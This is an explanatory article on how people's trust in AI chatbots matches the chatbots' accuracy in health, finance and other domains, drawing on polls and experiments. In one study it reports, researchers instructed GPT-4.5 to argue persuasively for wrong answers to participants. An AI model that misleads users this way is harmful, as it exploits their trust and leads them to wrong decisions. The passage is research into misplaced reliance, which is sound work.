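# Matching users' trust in AI to its accuracy in health, finance and other domains

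## Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how accurate that system is. Psychologists and engineers first studied it among people who ran automated machinery. Researchers now study it among patients, savers and other members of the public who take advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Unlike a factory controller, an LLM is asked questions of every kind, and its accuracy varies from one kind to another.

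Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95 in 100 questions about chest symptoms and 70 in 100 about pension tax (both figures are invented). A 60-year-old woman asks it whether tightness in her chest could be indigestion, and later asks how much of her pension she can take tax-free and whether to take it now. If she trusts both answers as much as the medical one deserves, she will accept tax answers she should have checked. If she trusts both only as much as the tax answer deserves, she may stay at home when the chatbot correctly advises her to call an ambulance. An intermediate level of trust would still be too high for the tax answer and too low for the medical one.

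### Terms

Researchers distinguish trust, reliance, trustworthiness and perceived competence, which everyday speech runs together. *Trust* is the woman's attitude that the chatbot will give good help in a situation where a wrong answer could do harm. Asking for a limerick requires no trust, because a bad one does no harm. *Reliance* is whether she follows the advice fully, partly or not at all. She relies on the chatbot when she calls the ambulance, and relies on it partly when she withdraws half the sum it suggested. *Trustworthiness* is how good the chatbot really is at the task, the 95 and the 70 in the example, whatever she thinks of it. *Perceived competence* is her own estimate of those two figures. She might put both at 90 because the chatbot once wrote her an excellent letter to the council.

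If her trust follows that estimate, she slightly undertrusts the chatbot on chest pain and badly overtrusts it on tax. *Overtrust* means trusting a system more than its accuracy on the task warrants, for example when she fills in her tax return from the chatbot's answer without opening the government's page. *Undertrust* means trusting it less than its accuracy warrants, for example when she waits for a morning appointment although the chatbot correctly told her to go to hospital.

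Trust depends on more than perceived competence. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) summarises a 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues that bases trust on ability, benevolence and integrity. A saver could think a chatbot knows pension law thoroughly and still distrust it because she suspects its maker of steering savers towards a partner company's funds.

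Users find these distinctions hard. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each saw fifteen AI assessments of skin lesions (XAI is AI that presents reasons for its output). Participants separately rated how far they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy they found it and how accurate they judged it to be, but struggled to tell the three apart. A survey question about whether people "trust" AI may therefore measure any mixture of these.

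### Where the idea came from

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) credits Muir (1987) with the idea of calibrated trust, meaning trust that corresponds exactly to what a system can do. Studies of chatbots still build on the account in *Trust in automation* (2004) by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They started from failures such as that of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See use the established terms *misuse* for the first kind of failure and *disuse* for the second, and they trace both in part to trust that does not match what the machine can do.

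Lee and See define *calibration* as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is undertrust, which they call distrust.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose a man uses two symptom checkers, one right 50% of the time and the other 95%, and rates his trust in them at 7 and 7.5 out of 10. His trust barely reflects the large difference in capability. If his ratings are read as probabilities, their average exactly matches the tools' average accuracy, but the ratings barely help him choose between the tools.

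*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. A person with high functional specificity has a separate level of trust for each function, as the woman with the chest pain and the pension needs to. A person with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as the system's capability changes. The woman would need to do this too if the government changed the tax rules after the chatbot's last update.

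There is some evidence that people can trust parts of a system separately, which is called functional specificity. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) had operators run a simulated process plant. The operators' trust rested mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, and distrust of one component did not spread to independent ones. Lee and See cite a 1992 experiment with the same result. However, the finding is less secure than it once looked, because the one replication attempt listed in FORRT's atlas, from 2021, failed to reproduce Muir and Moray's pattern of data.

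Even if the original result holds, plant operators could watch what each separate controller did, which a chatbot's user cannot do. Lee and See note that the specificity of operators' trust depends on the information they see and on their goals. A chatbot presents the same text box and fluent prose for a question about the heart or about a tax allowance.

Later writers disagree about whether a match is enough. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness, and allows that this can happen without calibration. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) is stricter and requires that the system's trustworthiness *cause* the trust. Someone who believes anything said confidently, and happens to have picked a very good chatbot,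 meets the first condition but not the second. If the chatbot gets worse, or the person asks about a subject it handles badly, nothing in the way they came to trust it would lead them to notice.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act. Workload, the effort of using the system, shortage of time, and the person's confidence in their own ability also influence this process. Lee (1992) had already measured this confidence in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could work by hand or turn over to three automatic controllers, and rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model that combined the two ratings with each person's standing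 bias accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variance in their use of the controllers.

A retired accountant may trust a chatbot on pensions but still ignore its advice because she trusts her own judgment more. Her greater confidence in herself may be misplaced. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that performed exactly as well as they did.

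People also weigh their confidence in the AI against their confidence in themselves when deciding whether to consult an LLM. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans in early 2024 to plan events such as a camping trip, with the option of seeing a plan from GPT-4. Participants asked for the advice more often when they had high confidence in the AI and low confidence in themselves. The researchers had deleted a key step from every AI plan. Participants who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they failed to check it thoroughly and missed key information.

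Reliance without trust is the more surprising case. A person with no doctor to call at night may act on a chatbot's answer without much believing it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) produced something similar in a laboratory study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which has since been withdrawn. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the wrong answer on the first four questions, and showed participants the right answer after each one. On the fifth question, 61% of this group still adopted the assistant's answer. In a survey afterwards, they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

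That gap is smaller than it looks, because each participant had started out unsure of the fifth question. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people in that position would have switched answers by chance. In a later experiment, they chose a final question that participants had answered correctly and with confidence. After the same run of failures, only 21% switched. Many of the original group seem to have switched more because they doubted themselves than because they trusted the assistant.

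Higher stakes can also reduce people's reliance on an AI without reducing their trust in it, though people often describe the effect as a change in trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. About one in nine said they adjusted their trust to the situation. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," wrote one, who put the figure at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. This makes more sense as a rule about reliance than about trust, since ChatGPT does not become less accurate because a question matters more (unless the important questions are also harder). Someone who thinks an answer has a 90% chance of being right can reasonably use it to choose a film, but not to decide to stay at home with chest pain.

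For these reasons many researchers aim at *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse. Raising or lowering trust is an imprecise way to achieve this. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task change how far people rely on AI without changing their trust in it. It also warns that lower trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether instead of choosing better when to use it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* reports that experimenters nonetheless measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI.

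### How health questions differ from money questions

If a chatbot attributes chest pain to indigestion and the cause is a blocked artery, the patient may find out within hours. A saver may not discover a poor choice of pension fund for twenty years, and even then cannot easily tell bad advice from a bad market. Feedback on health advice may also come late, and Jones and colleagues include dietary advice among their examples of this, along with financial and career advice. Their experiment on confidently held answers suggests how much the delay matters. When participants learned the right answer after each question, 67% went along with an assistant that had always been right and 21% with one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

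Subjects also differ in whether there is one right answer. A chest pain either comes from the heart or it doesn't, and a hospital can usually find out which. Tax law likewise sets how much of a pension a saver can take tax-free. But whether she should take the money now depends on her health, her other income, how much loss she can bear and what markets will do, so a later gain or loss doesn't prove whether the advice was sound. Some medical choices are also like this, such as whether a few more months of life justify a harsh treatment. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar point about personal and moral advice, and notes that shared values can foster trust there alongside perceived competence. In such cases, "accuracy" has to mean something closer to fit with the person's own aims, which makes it much harder to tell whether trust matches it.

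People mostly ask LLMs about things they do not already know, so they are badly placed to spot mistakes on their own. A patient can get a second opinion from an emergency line in minutes. A saver can look up the tax-free allowance, but she cannot check what returns will be over the next twenty years. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) argues that existing research gives little help with this problem because it mainly explains how users come to trust a system, not how to judge whether they should rely on a specific recommendation.

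Professionals and AI tools also differ in accountability. A doctor who misses a heart attack answers to a licensing body and perhaps to a court. Accountability is less clear for consumer health tools. A review of dermatology apps with AI features, cited by Ventura and colleagues, found limited validation and inconsistent disclosure of the apps' regulatory status. In finance, a licensed adviser owes the client a duty of care and carries professional indemnity insurance. AI tools offer no such protection (PYMNTS, *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*, 2026). Even so, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust AI for financial advice.

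The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated financial advice. The lawyer Gareth Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026) that this conclusion needs serious scrutiny. In October 2026 the regulator urged AI providers to make the limits of chatbot guidance clear (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). That month its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the FCA would not advocate a change in the law (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

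These rules affect trust as well as who pays after a mistake. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. A saver who trusts a chatbot in the same way, because it writes like an adviser, is relying on safeguards that do not cover the conversation under the FCA's current interpretation.

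## How people rate AI for health, money and other tasks

In spring 2026 the polling company Gallup asked 5,075 Americans aged 21 and over where they had looked for financial guidance in the past year, and how much confidence they had in each source's expertise. Gallup ran the poll with Edward Jones, a firm that sells advice from human advisers. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that 18% of those who had sought guidance had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Claude. Among all adults surveyed, about three in ten had at least some confidence in AI's financial expertise, including 3% who had a great deal. By comparison, 79% had at least some confidence in financial advisers' expertise, including roughly a quarter who had a great deal. Canadians gave similar ratings.

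Answers varied widely with age. The table combines figures from Kemp and from Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026), an Associated Press story on the poll. The two columns on use cover people who had sought guidance, and the last covers all adults in each generation.

| Generation | Used AI | Used a financial adviser | At least some confidence in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
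| Gen Z | about 25% | 14% | 32% |
| Millennials | about 25% | 21% | 36% |
| Gen X | 16% | 34% | 27% |
| Baby boomers | 7% | 55% | 15% |

Younger adults are about twice as likely as baby boomers to have some confidence in AI, but more than three times as likely to have used it. Confidence alone probably doesn't explain the gap in use, and Fortune cites price as one thing that deters young people from hiring an adviser.

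The headline of the same story contrasts the 20% of Americans who use AI for financial advice with "another 70%" who don't trust it. The two figures have different bases, so comparing them doesn't show that people are using something they distrust. The 18% who used AI are a share of the three-quarters of adults who had sought any guidance, which comes to roughly one adult in seven. About twice as many adults have some confidence in AI on money as have used it for that. The 70% may also include some users, although "another" implies a separate group.

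### Health compared with money

KFF, a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for information or advice about their physical or mental health in the past year (KFF, 2026). Among those who had used it for physical health, 69% trusted AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of adults who had not used it for physical health.

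The 69% describes only users, so it isn't directly comparable with Gallup's three in ten for money. Since 29% of adults had used AI for physical health, KFF's figures imply that about a third of all adults trust it for health information. Americans therefore seem to rate AI about equally on health and money, though the two questions were worded differently, which limits the comparison.

People trust AI more for everyday tasks than for health information. In a 2024 KFF poll, summarised in PcMED Project's *US Poll Results*, about one in three adults trusted health information from AI, while more than half trusted chatbots on practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance.

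A poll that asks about trust in AI in general can mislead about trust in AI on a particular subject. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 how much they trusted "the information provided by AI". According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 5% had a lot of trust and 45% had some. Adults aged 30 to 44 were the least trusting age group, at 42%. Yet millennials, who are roughly the same age group, had more confidence in AI on money than any other generation in Gallup's poll. NORC's age groups were small, so some of the contrast may be due to chance.

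### Why polls disagree about use

Estimates of how many people use AI for advice differ several-fold, largely because pollsters ask different groups different questions. Gallup found that 18% of people who sought financial guidance used AI for it. That is about 14% of all adults, and it would be about 22% of people who use AI in their personal lives, a group that made up 62% of adults in NORC's survey. A poll that puts the figure at half or more probably also counts looser uses than guidance, such as ever having asked a chatbot about a bill.

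Health poll results can depend heavily on the form of the question. In June 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 490 adults how often in the past year they had used an AI tool for health-related information. Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools* reports that 52% had done so at least once, far above the 32% KFF found eight months later. The name of the technology doesn't seem to be the reason. Verasight asked another 510 randomly assigned adults about a "large language model" instead, and its *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions* reports that 49% had used one. The three-point difference between the two groups is well within the margin of error.

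Light users are a more likely explanation. In Verasight's first group, 21% had used an AI tool only once or twice in the year, and 31% had used one at least monthly. KFF (2026) also asked about frequency in May 2026 and found a similar share of monthly users, 29%. Someone who once asked a chatbot about a rash may choose "once or twice" from a list, but answer no when asked whether they have sought health advice from AI. Using a stricter question, YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to AI *first* for health information.

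Some people also use AI without counting it as AI use. In KFF's March poll, 68% of adults said they had used a search engine for health information, and many search engines now show an AI-written summary above the results.

The wording of survey questions probably affects trust figures too. More than half of the roughly 1,600 adults in an April 2025 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey considered AI-generated health information reliable, according to TUN's *Survey Reveals Growing Trust in AI-Generated Health Information Among Americans*. People may find it easier to call information reliable than to say they trust the tool that produced it.

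### Experiments that vary the task

Unlike polls, experiments can change the task while keeping everything else the same. The best-known experiments predate chatbots and tested simpler algorithms. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as dating advice, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as financial advice. This is a form of algorithm aversion, or giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm. People may also turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. When the researchers presented a task as more objective, people became more willing to use an algorithm for it.

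Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*, published the same year. Their participants made a numerical estimate, saw advice and could then revise their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people, even when the task was as subjective as predicting romantic attraction.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared algorithms with different kinds of people. Castelo and colleagues used a qualified person, while Logg and colleagues used ordinary people's estimates. Participants' preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. A saver could reasonably trust a chatbot less than a financial adviser but more than a relative with no financial expertise.

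Medical studies usually compare AI with a doctor, and people tend to prefer the doctor. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. They attributed the reluctance to *uniqueness neglect*, the worry that a machine will treat a patient as an average case and miss what is different about them. People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, and when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision.

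A later review, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), gives both ideas some support. It pooled 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI to humans when they thought the AI was more capable at the task and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they tended to prefer the human. The review covers robots and conventional algorithms as well as chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about LLMs.

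The subject of a task can be hard to separate from how much authority the AI has. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 30,994 internet users in 35 countries gave in mid-2023. People were most willing to accept AI as a companion, followed by mental health adviser, teacher for their child and, last, doctor. The researchers present this order as robust.

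But the four statements differed in more than the role. The companion would "support me in day-to-day tasks", and the mental health chatbot would help someone talk through a minor problem. Both offer help that a person can ignore, whereas the AI doctor would diagnose the respondent, with no mention of a human doctor. Longoni and colleagues' participants lost their reluctance when a doctor kept the decision, so medicine might well have ranked higher if the statement had described AI helping a doctor.

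Willingness also varied widely between people in this survey. Trust in online information predicted it better than any other factor the researchers tested, in all four roles. Women were less willing than men in every role, with the largest gaps in medicine and teaching. Countries differed by nearly 30 percentage points even after the researchers adjusted for such factors. The survey took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and people have had far more contact with chatbots since.

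### Testing the explanations

Some recent figures fit the idea that people trust AI more with tasks they see as objective. Calculated as before, KFF's poll implies that about 23% of adults trust AI for mental health information, against about 33% for health information in general. Castelo and colleagues would predict this gap if people see a low mood as more subjective than a blood test. The 35-country survey points the other way, with mental health ahead of medicine, though the word "minor" may explain that. Subjectivity doesn't stop everyone from using AI, since 9% of American adults told KFF they had talked through personal mental health concerns with an AI as they might with a companion.

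People trust chatbots more on cooking than on health, possibly because a bad recipe does less harm than bad health advice. They may equally believe that chatbots know more about cooking, or find a recipe easier to check. The polls do not show which of these reasons matter. To test the effect of stakes, an experiment would have to keep the question the same and change only how serious a mistake would be. Some of the difference may also arise because people report caution as lower trust, as in the survey by Ryser and colleagues.

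LLMs pose a harder test for uniqueness neglect because users can tell a chatbot about themselves at length. KFF found that 41% of people who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes. Among all adults who had uploaded such information, 65% were concerned about its privacy. People who uploaded their records presumably expected an answer about their own case, which Longoni and colleagues' participants doubted a machine could give. But those who share that doubt may have chosen not to upload theirs. The worry persists in finance, where Bobbi Rebell, a financial planner quoted in Fortune, says of AI that "it's not asking you all the questions."

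Rebell also objects that no AI is a fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to act in the client's interest. This accountability may help explain why advisers top Gallup's ratings, but it cannot explain most of the order, because majorities of Americans also have at least some confidence in the financial expertise of family members and of friends or colleagues, none of whom hold a licence or owe a duty of care. Relatives do have goodwill, however. Novozhilova, Mays and colleagues (2024), in *More Capable, Less Benevolent*, surveyed 1,506 people about AI in education, healthcare and the creative arts, and respondents rated AI's ability above its benevolence in all three fields. People may therefore trust a relative over a chatbot on money even if they think the chatbot knows more.

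Cost and lack of alternatives explain why people use AI better than they explain why people trust it. In KFF's March poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. That second share was 38% among users under 30 and 6% among those aged 50 and over. The poll also found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, but insurance made no difference to its use for physical health. The pattern is weaker for financial guidance. Kemp reports that among people who had sought guidance, 21% of the financially stressed had used AI, compared with 15% of those Gallup classed as financially fulfilled. Human advisers were used by 14% of the stressed group and 60% of the fulfilled group.

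In NORC's survey, 35% of adults with incomes under $30,000 had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, compared with 58% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of alternatives also raised trust. On health, however, NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. People who have to depend on a chatbot may come to trust it more, or people who already trust it may be less inclined to find a doctor.

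People who have used AI for health cite convenience more often than reliability as a major reason. In a KFF survey, 65% of them said a major reason was wanting quick information or support, while only 18% said a major reason was that AI is as reliable as a health care provider.

### What stated trust predicts

People who say they trust AI are much more likely to use it. KFF's percentages imply that about 20% of adults trusted AI for health information and had used it for physical health in the past year. About 13% trusted it but had not used it, 9% had used it with little or no trust, and 58% neither trusted nor used it. About 60% of those who trusted it had used it, compared with roughly 13% of the rest. NORC found a similar pattern for AI in general, with 80% of daily users reporting some or a lot of trust, compared with 20% of people who never use it.

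NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. This is plausible, since trust may lead people to try a chatbot and good answers may then build trust, but a single survey cannot show which comes first. People who got bad answers may also have stopped using chatbots, which would leave a more satisfied group of users even if nobody's opinion had changed.

Trust is a weaker guide to changes in use over time. The share of adults who use AI for health at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, according to KFF. Trust in its health information was about one in three in 2024 and, by the calculation above, about the same in early 2026. The polls worded their questions differently, so trust may have moved somewhat, but it did not rise as much as use. Many people also use AI without saying they trust it. PYMNTS's *AI’s Real ROI Test* cites a global study by KPMG and Melbourne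 Business School in which 66% of people used AI weekly and 46% trusted it, so at least 20% used it weekly without saying they trusted it.

A trust rating also doesn't show how carefully someone reads an answer. In KFF's May poll, 69% of people who use AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, compared with 51% of others. Practice may have taught them to spot errors, or they may have noticed few. Confident users who can pick out the wrong answers run little risk by trusting the rest, but those who overestimate their ability may check less than they should.

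Lower trust does not reliably lead to more checking. In KFF's March poll, 62% of users trusted AI on mental health, compared with 69% on physical health. But 42% of those who had used it for mental health followed up with a professional, compared with 58% of those who had used it for physical health.

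## How people infer what an AI can do from what they have seen

People can't test a chatbot on every question they might ask it. A woman who has asked about a rash, a recipe and a parking fine has to guess from those three answers whether the chatbot can also explain her pension statement. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the *human generalization function*. It maps one question and the model's answer to the person's belief that the model will get a different question right.

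Researchers used a survey to measure how people infer what an LLM can do from an answer they have seen. Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that an LLM would answer it correctly, then saw how an LLM had answered another question and could revise the estimate. The researchers did not name the LLM. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 standard test sets on subjects such as law, clinical knowledge and logic puzzles.

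Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change them, and used more of those. Given one case in which people revised their estimate and one in which they did not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, so people seem to generalise in fairly regular ways. BERT predicted, for example, that a wrong answer about chemistry makes people doubt an LLM on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom does not make them trust its arithmetic more. It also predicted that people revise their estimates more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Over 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

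### When a more capable model does worse

People decide which questions to give a model based on what they believe it can do, and Vafa and colleagues argue that this can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and always gets the right answer. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may assume it can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

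An ordinary benchmark misses a model's effect on what people ask it, because the benchmark's designers fix the mix of questions in advance. Vafa and colleagues instead calculate performance as the sum over all questions of h(x|f) × t(x, f(x)), where h(x|f) is the share of a user's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A better model has a t of 1 on more questions, but it can also change h by leading people to ask things it can't answer.

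The second user still gets twice as many right answers as the first, if both ask the same number of arithmetic questions. She is worse off only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her, which is plausible if she is asking about a drug dose but unlikely if she is asking about a crossword clue.

The researchers then scored eight real models from 2024 or earlier on how well their performance matched people's expectations, which the researchers estimated with BERT. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for someone who would use a model only if they were 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

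This is weak evidence that people would be better off with Alpaca. The score weights wrong answers so heavily that it mostly reflects how much people doubted each model on the questions it got wrong, and GPT-4 gains almost nothing from getting fewer wrong. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, which implies that, on average, people gave them roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering questions they went on to get wrong. The safer conclusion is that people were about as bad at predicting GPT-4's mistakes as those of much weaker models.

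### Expecting what is hard for people to be hard for AI

In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that people predicted other people's answers better than an LLM's. One reason may be that people use the same rules to predict both. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this *human projection*, the assumption that whatever makes a task hard for humans makes it hard for AI.

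One study tested how well people predict ChatGPT's accuracy, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answered 82% correctly and did about equally well on problems that people found easy and hard. Participants expected its accuracy to fall steeply with difficulty, from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easiest and underestimated it on the hardest. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people also overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks.

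Projection also affects what people conclude from each answer. Strong mathematics students rarely fail easy problems, so a teacher who sees a student fail one has good reason to think the student is weak. Participants reasoned about ChatGPT in the same way. They lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. But ChatGPT's failures were spread evenly across difficulty levels, so failing an easy problem was no stronger evidence of low overall ability than failing a hard one.

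Someone who thinks of an AI as having a single level of ability may also give it every task or none. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times between a random person and an AI to solve a problem, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the researchers presented the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box".

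Each group had fewer than 60 people, although a larger earlier sample also showed less all-or-nothing use with the black box. The mistake had only a small effect in this case. On a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems, giving every problem to the AI would produce about 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but current models still fail at things people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Types of question that people found harder tended to be easier for the models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did particularly badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the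 easiest tasks for people. The exam includes only questions that at least one of a panel of slightly older models got wrong, so the results are better evidence of where models fail than of how often they fail on everyday questions.

Many people upload medical records to chatbots. A patient may photograph a blood test and get an impressive explanation of a rare disorder. She would naturally infer from the explanation that the chatbot had also read the numbers correctly, but it could be worse at reading test results than at explaining disorders.

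An AI's answer to one question can be a poor guide to how it will answer a nearly identical one. Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each question and asked each version repeatedly. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 93.4% of the time on a single try, but its chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each averaged only 73.7%. When one of the twelve best models failed on any of the four versions, it usually failed on just one, so a user who sees a mistake learns little about how the model will do on a slightly different question.

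Judging a model subject by subject doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that LLMs' accuracy varied greatly between prediction tasks built from the same dataset, and that expertise in the subject did not explain the variation. The paper recommends checking a model on each task, and found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were a comparatively unreliable guide. A saver who has found that a chatbot explains pension rules well still knows little about how well it estimates her retirement income.

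### Trust after an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people may abandon a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first study, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done. Before the paid round, some saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model alongside the true results. Others made their own forecasts, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

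Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who had seen a model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though the model was more accurate than the participants. This held even for people who had seen it outperform them. The researchers' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

Chatbot users may be more forgiving than Dietvorst's participants because they can keep the useful parts of an answer, whereas those participants had to accept all ten of the model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same three researchers, describes how letting people adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts can keep them using it. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% said that factual errors in ChatGPT's answers had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a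 small loss and 31% a large one. These figures are self-reported, and some of the large losses probably happened during the survey itself, when participants who had never heard of such errors saw an example. Jones and colleagues' participants were less forgiving, since most who were confident of their own answer ignored an assistant that had just failed four times.

The kind of mistake an AI makes also affects whether people use it again. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. One group saw useless answers that were understandable, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw stranger mistakes, such as an answer about baby food brands to the same question. Other parents had rated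 the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

Trust fell 75% further in the group that saw the strange answers. In this group, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to a collection of articles, compared with 49% in the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% in the other group. These percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the size of the effect on actual use is uncertain.

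Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the parents read too much into the strange answers. Dewey selects from answers that people have already checked, so even if it picks one that is absurdly wrong for the question, that doesn't mean its other advice is wrong. This argument would not apply to a chatbot that writes its own answers.

### How long the damage lasts

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to track how trust recovers after an AI makes errors. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a percentage showing how confident it was. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they were correct. For most of the game, the AI showed higher confidence when its answers were right. But after ten rounds, one group saw five wrong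 answers in a row, all shown with high confidence.

This group bet an average of 5 cents over the game, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. They judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the other group. Five correct answers given with low confidence did less damage.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors. A single error lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be due to chance, while five lowered them by 1.4 cents. After the fortieth round, people who had seen five errors had nearly recovered their *discrimination*, meaning their ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They judged its answers correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% in the group that had seen none. But they still bet less, 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. This may be partly because they had lost confidence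 in themselves, since they were betting on their own judgement of the AI.

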